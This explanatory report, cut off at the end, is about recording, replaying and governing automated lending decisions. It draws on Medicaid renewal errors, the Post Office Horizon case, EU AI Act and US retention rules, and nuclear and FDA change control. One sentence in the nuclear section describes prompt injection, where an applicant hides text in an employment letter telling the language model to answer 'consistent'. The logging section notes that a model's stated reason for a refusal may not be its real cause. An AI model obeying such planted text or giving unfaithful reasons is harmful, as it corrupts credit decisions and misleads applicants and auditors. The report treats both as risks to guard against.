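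CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), announced on 21 September, reported that nearly 500,000 people in 30 states were affected. Both figures were slightly too high. GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, later put the number of states at 29. About 420,000 people had lost coverage in 28 of them, and the other state corrected its system before removing anyone. CMS officials said all 420,000 had their coverage back by January 2024.

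Some states had wrongly believed that they complied. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not read the federal guidance as requiring a check for each person, and had programmed the system accordingly. Because the software did what its designers intended, it would have passed a test against their specification. CMS has since issued a template with a separate line for the individual-level check. States must list each requirement beside its regulation number, say whether they comply, and give evidence.

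Rewriting the systems would take time, so USDS suggested a temporary fix. Before each month's renewals, the state copies its live data into a separate test system and runs the renewals there. Staff search the results for people the software would wrongly remove, renew them by hand in the real system, and only then start the real run. Other states reviewed individuals manually. By April 2024, some states had made permanent fixes, while others still relied on temporary ones. CMS officials warned that large system changes could have unintended consequences for enrollees.

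GAO reports that a defect in California kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have lost coverage. A state that relies on complaints will tend to miss this kind of error, because people wrongly kept on, unlike those wrongly removed, usually have no reason to complain.

States have until 31 December 2026 to show CMS that they meet the existing renewal requirements. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that the 2025 law also requires many changes to the same computer systems. It describes a Michigan woman whom the state wrongly refused in 2025 because of a system error, and who spent months getting the decision reversed. When six-monthly renewals begin in January 2027, any remaining fault in a state's renewal software could affect the same adults twice a year.

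## Recording a decision so that it can be rebuilt

People usually challenge a decision weeks or years after an organisation has made it, when the facts, model and rules may all have changed. The organisation then has to rely on its decision record.

### What the record contains

This is the lender's record of Monday's approval. All the entries are invented:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
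| Case | Application 20731, a loan of $15,000 |
| Times | Cut-off 14:00, decision 14:06, calculation date 6 July |
| Evidence | Income of $52,000 from the payroll company, retrieved at 13:52, plus the credit file and employment letter, each with a hash |
| Model inputs | The exact values the scoring model received |
| Baseline | 4f82c6e1 |
| Policy | January version, approve at 0.70 or above |
| Intermediate results | Language model's answer "consistent", with its release name and settings |
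| Result | Score 0.72, approve |
| What would change the result | An income below about $49,600 |
| Authority | Automatic approval allowed up to $20,000, no human reviewer |
| Later events | 7 July: payroll company corrects income to $46,000, approval marked stale |

The baseline identifier is useless unless the lender also keeps the list it refers to and the files on that list. The record holds the income both as it arrived and as the model received it, because software often converts a value or fills in a blank in between. With both values, an auditor can tell whether an error came from the source or the conversion. The system added the last row on Tuesday without changing the others.

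Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also store the reason for accepting or rejecting each piece of evidence, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date document. Without that record, a reviewer who later asks a language model to explain the decision may get a plausible guess. Their software can produce a "counterfactual certificate", which lists changes that would alter the outcome, found by running the same decision rules on altered inputs. In their example, the software allows an action but would send it to a person for review if a supporting document were removed. The $49,600 in the lender's record is the same kind of entry.

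If a person took part in the decision, the record should name them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, warns that firms often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP recommends recording the reviewer, their authority to decide, what would make them step in, and where they can send a difficult case.

A system of several agents needs more records, because each agent works from what the previous one passed on. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* gives the example of a risk agent that leaves an income detail out of its summary. The agent that makes the final decision never receives it, so an explanation based only on the last step will miss the cause. The lender therefore has to keep every report that passes between agents.

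Han derives a minimum size for such a record. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, identifying the right one takes at least three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. In general, the record B must satisfy H(B) ≥ H(T|Y), where H measures uncertainty in bits, T is the process and Y is the outcome. A record that meets this minimum can still be inadequate, because a firm can fill it with unrelated information.

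### Reconstructing, replaying and deciding again

In October, the bank examiner from the earlier example asks about Monday's approval. The lender's staff can answer in several ways:

| Method | What staff do | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Read the stored facts, versions and results | What did the lender rely on? | $52,000, 0.72, approve |
| Replay | Run the old baseline on the frozen evidence | Does that system produce that outcome from that evidence? | 0.72, approve |
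| Replay with a correction | Run the old baseline on the corrected evidence | Did the wrong income change the outcome? | 0.67, refuse |
| Fresh decision | Run today's baseline on today's file | What would the lender decide now? | Refuse |

Reconstruction still works after the model is gone, but it relies on the stored score. If an engineer had typed in 0.72 by hand, only a replay could reveal that. A fresh decision can help the lender decide whether to offer a new loan, but it is not evidence that July's approval was improper. Staff who have only today's system may present its answer as a replay.

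A replay has to use the original calculation date as well as the original versions. If all the inputs are the same, the policy software of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues should return the same decision, reasons and matching rules. Only the entry number and the clock time of the new run may differ.

The lender may be unable to run the hosted language model again, or may get a different answer from it. The lender can still replay the rest of the process by using the model's stored answer, "consistent". This checks the score and the policy rules, but not the model's reading of the letter. The lender should label the result as a partial replay.

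### The applicant whom the new model would not deny

Han's third study used a simple credit model, not a language model. Han trained two versions on a public dataset of home-equity credit lines from FICO, the credit-scoring company. Both used the same code and five variables, but Han trained the first on 5,808 records and the second on 7,745. Han then ran both on 1,937 records that were in neither training set.

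In this model, unlike the lender's, a higher score means a worse risk. The policy approves applicants with scores below 0.45, refers those from 0.45 up to 0.55 to a person, and denies the rest.

The two versions had almost the same AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad risk above a randomly chosen good one. Han found an AUC of 0.7901 for the old version and 0.7899 for the new one. But 23 applicants, about 1.2%, got a different outcome. For one of them, case 2270, the score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which changed a denial to a referral.

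Each version gave case 2270 the same score in all ten of its runs. A bank that tested only whether its current model was stable would have found no problem, but it still could not have reproduced the denial.

Suppose the bank kept only the new version. An auditor who runs case 2270 would get a referral instead of the denial that needs explaining. The bank could use the new version to find which factors raised the applicant's score, but the answer would describe the new version's weights. If the bank had stored the old score, the auditor could see that 0.5580 is above the limit of 0.55, but not what produced that score.

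With the old version, Han could reproduce the denial and test the reasons given for it. Han ran three tests, changing only one factor in each. Each change brought the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as expected if the stated reasons were correct.

Keeping this model requires storing only sixteen numbers: five weights, a constant, and an average and a spread for each of the five variables. The model uses the averages and spreads to standardise the variables, multiplies each by its weight, adds the results to the constant and converts the total into a probability. Archiving the weights without the averages and spreads would produce wrong scores, so a bank should test the archived copy on a few old cases before it retires the live one.

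All 23 applicants whose decisions changed had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their scores moved no further than a typical applicant's. Han also tried 39 pairs of thresholds, and at least 14 decisions changed under every pair. The 1.2% figure still shouldn't be used as a forecast for other lenders, because the old version's training records were a random three-quarters of the new version's, so both versions learned from the same population. A real update, with newer borrowers, could easily change more decisions.

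### A perfect score for approving everyone

In a fourth study, Han gave language models 32 of the same real applications. The old credit model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. Han left out the 23 applicants whose outcomes had changed, so that borderline cases wouldn't distort the results.

The most repeatable set-up was the small Llama model called once at temperature zero. For each application, it produced the same text in all five runs. It approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 whom the credit model had denied.

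Ten agents built on the same model, also at temperature zero, repeated their full text in only 21 of the 32 cases. But they did distinguish between applicants, with 15 denials, 15 referrals and two approvals. With fifty agents and no temperature set, the small model denied 30 applicants and referred two, while a larger Llama model referred 30 and denied two. In that setup, the choice of model affected the outcome more than anything in the application did.

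The study can't show how many of the approvals were mistakes, because the credit model's denials don't prove that those 12 people would have failed to repay. A wider spread of verdicts doesn't make the ten agents more accurate either. A successful replay shows that the lender kept the right files, but the lender needs repayment data to find out whether the decisions were good.

### Logs that reveal tampering

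A decision record is weak evidence if the lender could have rewritten it before the examiner arrived. An append-only log reduces this risk because it allows new entries but not edits or deletions. An administrator with enough access can usually get around this restriction, so engineers also make changes detectable.

The usual method is a hash chain. The software calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous record's hash:

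hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by Rᵢ)

If someone changes Monday's income from $52,000 to $46,000, Monday's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that a person who controls the whole store can rewrite the entire chain. An ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in a few seconds.

To prevent this, the lender can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. Someone who alters Monday's record on Wednesday then can't produce a chain that matches the hash the auditor received on Monday night. They could still alter the record unnoticed before Monday's hash is sent, so a lender worried about its own staff should send the hash more often.

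A digital signature helps identify who made an entry. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed those exact contents, so it does little to identify the signer if a whole department shares the key. A timestamp from an outside service shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the lender could still have written the record long after the event it describes.

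None of these tools can establish that the contents are true, just as a matching hash didn't make the $52,000 income correct. Numbering the entries exposes a deleted one, but none of the tools can reveal an event that nobody logged.

Logs are just as limited as evidence of a model's reasons. If a language model refuses an application and adds "because of a recent late payment", the log preserves that explanation exactly. But the model generated the explanation too, and might have refused the application even without the late payment. Han defines the value of an explanation as the share of the process that the record covers, multiplied by how faithfully the record reflects the real cause. If the second factor is zero, more logging adds nothing. This formula is a definition rather than an empirical finding, since Han did not measure either factor.

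The lender can test a stated reason, such as a late payment, by removing it from the file and running the case again several times. If the output is still a refusal, the late payment was probably not decisive. The lender should run this test soon after the decision and store the result, because the provider may later retire the model.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, based on records that its software supplier, Fujitsu, could alter. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

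In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a civil case, the High Court found that software errors had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Fujitsu's logs were too incomplete to show what its staff had done. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it recorded when those users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. One powerful role was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. The whole support team held that role for many years, although Fujitsu's own documents said they should not. Auditors reported weak controls in 2011, and Fujitsu did not promptly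 correct them.

Fujitsu had a change procedure for altering branch data, which the High Court called "piecemeal and ad hoc". Staff completed a substantial share of the forms after making the change, and in many cases the person who requested a change was also assigned to monitor it. The records were so poor that the experts on both sides could only estimate how often staff had used their access.

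A hash chain alone would not have protected the subpostmasters, because it would have preserved a transaction that someone else had inserted under a subpostmaster's name. Each entry also needed to be signed with a key that Fujitsu's support staff didn't hold.

Subpostmasters had little chance of proving a fault themselves. They could view their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Keystroke records were in separate audit data, which the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, and a Fujitsu witness said this was deliberate.

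The problem was worse because English criminal law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Prosecutors previously had to show that the computer was working properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts that the Post Office argued for ending that requirement in 1999, and that its Horizon prosecutions began in 2000, the year the change took effect. A subpostmaster then needed evidence of a fault, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could search the systems that held it.

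The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and better logs would not have helped a defendant who never received them. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on changing the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute's notice about the consultation, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. A decision record contains both kinds, since the applicant's employment letter is recorded and the score of 0.72 is generated by software. A court would have to decide which rule applies to a log that mixes the two.

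### What the law requires organisations to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it. A lender that builds its own credit model may be both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Lifetime of the system |
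| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documents, quality-management documents and approvals | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires systems to log events that help people identify risks or a substantial modification, and monitor the system. It itemises what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Lenders have to work out for themselves which events to log for credit decisions.

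*Article 18*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists the documents that providers must keep for ten years. The list doesn't include a runnable copy of the model. A lender could keep every listed document, delete its logs after six months, and in the third year be able to show how the system was supposed to work but not what it did with a particular applicant.

Six months is only the minimum. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require keeping logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Six months is hard to defend for a five-year loan. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

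These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products in Annex I.

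A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives a private lender a reason to keep an old design even when a better one is available. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The records include the application, the information used to evaluate it and any written reasons for a refusal. The rule doesn't mention a working copy of the model, so a lender can comply and still be unable to reproduce the decision.

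Banks also follow supervisors' guidance on managing models. Han notes that the 2026 version, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI. If a bank used the lender's system, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the language model that reads employment letters, although both contribute to the same decision. The bank would still have to give a refused applicant the real reasons.

IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have record-retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs. A lender can check whether its staff can find the records by choosing an old application at random each month and asking them to rebuild the decision.

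### Keeping less personal data

A complete record of a loan decision contains a payslip, a borrowing history and perhaps a letter that mentions an illness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased, although an organisation may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. The AI Act doesn't override these rules, and its Articles 19 and 26 allow data protection law to change the six-month period for keeping logs.

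Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the link to the next record. The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain. It encrypts each applicant's evidence under a separate key, stores the encrypted evidence elsewhere and puts only a hash in the chain. To erase the evidence, the lender destroys the key, which makes the evidence unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

A plain hash of the income could still reveal it, because there are only a million whole-dollar incomes up to $1 million, and a computer can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. The lender should therefore combine the income with a long random number before hashing, keep that number secret, and destroy it along with the key.

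The lender can also delete the record in stages. To replay a decision by Han's credit model, the lender needs the applicant's five values, the old model and the thresholds. It doesn't need the payslip, and it could replace the applicant's name with a code. But nobody can check whether the income was right without the payslip, so the lender should keep the documents until the time for complaints has passed. If a dispute begins, it has to suspend deletion for that case.

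*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, that providers use to find and correct bias. Providers must pseudonymise the data or protect it in a similar way, restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The lender could apply the same conditions to its archive. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order the organisations it supervises to keep data it needs to check compliance, so there needs to be a way to pause scheduled deletions.

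Deleting data early doesn't always protect the person it is about. Subpostmasters could no longer see their own transactions after a few weeks, and those entries were among the few records they could have used in their defence. The lender could give each applicant a signed copy of her decision record when it makes the decision. She could keep it for as long as she liked, and if the lender later altered its version, the two would no longer match.

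## Deciding which changes need approval

The lender's baseline has thirteen lines, and staff may want to change several of them in a week. If the credit committee had to approve every change, it would be reviewing spelling corrections while urgent repairs waited. But an edit such as "any significant conflict" could loosen lending policy without the committee knowing if engineers approved their own changes.

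Regulated industries mostly follow the same sequence to decide which changes need approval. Someone first checks whether the change could affect anything that matters. If it could, they check whether the system would stay within the bounds of its last approval. These bounds must be written down for the process to work. If the system would stay within them, the change goes to the owner of that part of the system. If that is unclear, the change goes to an independent reviewer. If the system would go beyond them, the change needs the agreement of whoever gave the last approval, which for a reactor or a medical device is the regulator.

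### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

The operator of an American nuclear plant may change the plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes the tests in a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59. The limits on such changes are in the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyses the accidents the plant must withstand.

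The rule's text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, begins with a screen. A modification counts as a change only if it affects a function that the design relies on, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. Repainting an office would not count, but replacing a cooling pump would. The operator then checks whether the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications, which are part of the licence. If it doesn't, eight questions remain:

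1. Would a known type of accident become more frequent?
2. Would important safety equipment become more likely to malfunction?
3. Would a known accident have worse consequences?
4. Would a known malfunction have worse consequences?
5. Could a new type of accident happen?
6. Could important equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed?
7. Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
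8. Does the change depart from the method of analysis that the safety case relies on?

For the first four questions, only a "more than minimal" increase counts. If the answer to any question is yes, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. The NRC adopted the "more than minimal" wording in 1999. The previous rule also let operators make some changes without approval, but it had no allowance for minimal increases (Federal Register, 1999).

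If an operator replaces a pump with one of the same capacity from another maker, the answers may all be no. But if the new pump has digital controls, one software fault could stop every pump of that type at once, and the safety report may not cover this. The answer to the sixth question would then be yes, even if the new pump is more reliable than the old one.

The fifth and sixth questions are useful for AI systems because comparing accuracy doesn't answer them. When the lender added a language model to read employment letters, it created a new way to fail, because an applicant could hide a sentence in the letter telling the model to answer "consistent". The scoring model doesn't have this weakness, since it reads only numbers. The eighth question is there because a team can make a poor change look acceptable by choosing an easier test.

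The operator answers all these questions itself and has an obvious reason to prefer "no". The rule therefore requires a written evaluation explaining why each change did not need an amendment, and a summary report to the NRC at least every 24 months. The operator must also keep records of changes to the plant until its licence ends. Inspectors can check the judgements later, but by then the changes are already in place.

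### Approving a medical device's future changes in advance

The nuclear rule deals with each change as it comes up. That works better for a plant that replaces a pump every few years than for a machine-learning model that its maker retrains every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new marketing submission when a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and retraining could easily do that.

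In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail what a plan should contain, and the current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also explains when a modification still needs a submission. Such guidance contains recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised can be breaking the law.

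The first part, the description of modifications, should list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with the reason for each. The FDA would find "improve the model" too vague. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every device will get the same version. Versions could differ if each hospital's device adapts to its own patients.

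The modification protocol is the second part, and it is usually where most of the work lies. For each listed change, it covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep test data away from the people training the model
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining
- how it will test the new version, with pass marks fixed in advance
- how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results

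The impact assessment comes third. For each change, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the original device and weighs the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. It then explains how the changes would affect each other and what their combined effect would be.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also thinks a plan should generally not change the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), because reviewers would struggle to judge in advance whether such a change was safe. Exceptions can include naming an additional component that works with the device. Changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to switch to a cheaper but less accurate model. Some changes may be unsuitable for a plan on any device.

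One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose that the original device detects 92% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. A retrained version must then produce significantly fewer false alarms while still detecting at least 90% of episodes, with enough test data to show that neither result is due to chance.

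In the FDA's first scenario, the new version passes. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases it without asking the FDA again.

In the second, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this improvement, but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and doctors might treat a patient differently because of one.

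A change on the list can still fail its tests. The protocol should state that the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may run the test again only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan itself, such as a broken test computer. But the manufacturer conducts the investigation, and a team under pressure can usually find something wrong with a test it has just failed. A lender copying this rule should have someone outside the team agree to any second attempt, and should keep both results.

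Sometimes the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard, the set of accepted answers the model is tested against. The plan covered the retraining but not the new standard, so the company needs a new submission. If it released the update anyway, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

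Manufacturers must make every planned change under their quality system. On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its quality-system requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two substantially similar, so the switch probably affects mainly the paperwork for an existing plan.

The lender has no equivalent regulator to approve its models, but its credit committee could use the same approach. It could give staff standing approval to retrain the scoring model every quarter on the same variables, provided the new version passes stated tests. Staff could then have released version 4.2 without a meeting, leaving the committee more time for cases that needed a decision.

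### Substantial modification in Europe

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

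Article 43 has an exception much like the FDA's plan. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The lender's scoring model doesn't qualify, because it changes only when staff retrain it and install a new file. The lender could still rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

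FDA staff review a device maker's plan and can reject it, but under the AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. A lender that built its own model would therefore write the plan, assess it, and later decide whether a change fell within it. The lender would need its own independent reviewer to get anything like the FDA's scrutiny. A lender that buys a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk.

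"Substantial" has no numerical threshold. If retraining a model changes 1% of its decisions, whether this affects compliance depends on whose decisions change. Lenders have until December 2027 to determine which changes count as substantial.

### Annex 22 and the decision not to retest

The draft Annex 22 for medicine factories covers the narrower question of whether a change means the model needs retesting. Clause 10.1 requires the manufacturer to document each change, evaluate whether to retest, and justify any decision not to. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a consultancy's guide to the draft, treats retesting as the default and says manufacturers must also justify running only some of the tests.

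The clause requires the factory to explain in writing why it can take the easier option of relying on its old test results, but it doesn't require the factory to send the change to a regulator. If the factory that inspects vials by camera switches to more reflective glass, someone has to write down why the old results still apply. In trying to explain this, they may realise that the results no longer apply.

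The nuclear rule also requires an operator to explain in writing why it did not seek an amendment. A weak justification such as "Minor change, no impact expected" would still complete the form, and only a reader who asks for the reasoning would reject it.

### US banks choose their own limits

American bank supervisors have moved away from detailed instructions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

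In its new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve asks banks to match the timing and depth of validation to how much a model matters and how often it changes. The guidance doesn't list which changes need approval. It isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

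The guidance describes good review as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get something changed. The last condition is easy to neglect, but without it a junior analyst may find a serious fault in version 4.2 and be unable to stop its release.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as "no loan without a complete application". A bank that applied change control only to "models" in this sense would leave out other parts of the system that can also reverse a decision.

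In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

In November, the OCC (2026) published a supervisory framework for its examiners covering "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. It intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

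Its main suggestion is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the lender should examine a small change to its payment step more closely than a full replacement of the model that summarises meetings.

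### Sorting eight changes to the loan system

Suppose the lender's credit committee has approved a plan for quarterly retraining. Staff may release a new version of the scoring model if it uses the same variables, is no less accurate, and changes the outcome of no more than 2% of a fixed set of 2,000 past applications. The lender might then sort its changes like this:

| Change | Could it alter a decision? | Is it within the approved bounds? | Who approves it |
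|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the public help page | No | Yes | The engineer, who records it |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Possibly | Yes, if old letters get the same answers apart from normal variation | The prompt's owner |
| Install a security update to the serving software | Possibly, through rounding | Yes, if old cases get the same outcomes | The operations manager |
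| Retrain the scoring model on newer loans | Yes | Yes, if it passes the tests in the plan | The model's owner |
| Move to a new release of the hosted language model | Yes | No, because the plan doesn't cover it | An independent reviewer |
| Change "any conflict" to "any significant conflict" in the prompt | Yes | No, because it alters lending policy | The credit committee |
| Raise the approval threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 | Yes | No, because it alters lending policy | The credit committee, which also sets the transition rule |
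| Replace the scoring model with one that reads bank transactions | Yes | No, because it brings in new data and new kinds of error | An independent reviewer, then the credit committee |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. The model's owner can approve retraining, even though it alters every number in the model, but adding the single word "significant" to the prompt needs the committee's approval.

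Several rows depend on a test result, so the lender can't finish sorting a change until it has tested the change on some old cases. If a spelling correction in the prompt unexpectedly changes the answers to twenty letters, the correction moves down the table and goes to the independent reviewer.

The 2% limit is a choice too. The credit-model refresh in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* changed 1.2% of decisions, so it would meet this plan's limit but exceed a limit of 1%. A lender could reasonably set a lower limit for changes from approval to refusal, because those changes leave applicants worse off. It should choose its limits before it sees any results.

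The person proposing a change shouldn't pick its row, since a higher row means less work. A colleague can sort it in a few minutes. The independent reviewer should also re-sort a random sample of the changes that staff approved themselves, much as an NRC inspector can review an operator's evaluations.

### Large changes in small pieces

Any numerical limit can tempt people to split a change into smaller ones that each fall within it. Suppose the lender's head of lending could move the threshold without the committee's approval if the move changed the outcome of no more than 2% of past applications. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 changed 7% of outcomes in the earlier comparison, so the committee would have to decide. But five rises of 0.01 would each change about 28 of the 2,000 outcomes, or 1.4%, so the head of lending could make all five in five weeks without the committee's approval.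 The table therefore lists every threshold change, however small, as needing committee approval.

The same thing can happen unintentionally. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator compares each proposed change with a safety report that includes the changes it has already made under the rule. This lets engineers assess each proposal against the plant as it now stands, but it also moves the starting point. If a 2% rise in the frequency of an accident counted as minimal, twenty such rises in a row would increase the frequency by almost 50% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) without any single step needing approval.

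The FDA's approach protects better against this because it recommends testing each new version against the original device as well as the previous version. In the intensive care example, suppose the first retraining lowers detection from 92% to 90.5% and the second lowers it to 89%. Each retrained version is within two points of the one before, but the second retrained version fails because it is three points below the original.

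US law adds a similar safeguard for comparisons between devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device had a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use a later version only after that version has gone through its own submission.

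For the lender, the equivalent is to compare every release with the last baseline that the committee approved in full. After two threshold increases of 0.01 each, about 56 past applications (2.8%) would have a different outcome than under that baseline, so the second increase would go to the committee.

This comparison can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose one retraining turns 30 approvals into refusals and the next turns the same 30 back. The newest version matches the approved baseline, but real applicants like those 30 were refused in between. The lender should therefore also keep a running total of decisions that flip from one release to the next, which here would be 60. A high total with little net change from the baseline suggests that the model is unstable near the threshold, and the reviewer should find out why before the next retraining.

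Adding up separate results can still underestimate the effect of changes that interact. At present, the lender sends any application with a flagged employment letter to a person, who clears most of them. One team rewords the prompt, and the model flags 120 of 2,000 letters instead of 20. Few outcomes change, because people clear the extra ones. Another team proposes refusing flagged applications automatically to save time, and tests this on the old baseline, where it affects at most 20 applicants. Each change looks small on its own, but with both in place the lender would refuse 120 people. For this reason, the FDA's impact assessment covers how one change affects another. The lender can check for such effects by testing each proposal together with every other change waiting for release.

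Once the committee has reviewed the full difference between the current system and the old baseline, the lender can make the current system the new approved baseline and restart the count from zero. If members approve it after reviewing only the latest release, the starting point moves just as it does under the nuclear rule. Requiring a full review at least once a year would be sensible even if the count stays low, because the 2,000 past applications become outdated, and a change that hardly affects them may affect this year's applicants much more.

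## Retesting after a change

Before the lender releases a change, it has to work out which earlier test results still apply. Rerunning every test after every edit would be safe, but it would waste time and money on parts the edit can't affect. Correcting the public help page, for example, can't alter how well version 4.1 predicts repayment.

### When an old result can stand in for a new one

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out six conditions for reusing a stored result. Suppose that on 1 June the lender tested whether its system approves equally creditworthy applicants of different ages at similar rates. In July it wants to rely on that result to release a new version. In the paper's notation, a is the new version, P is the lender's testing policy, k is the test, q is the stored result, and t is the current time. The paper uses "digest" to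 mean a hash.

| Condition | Notation | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
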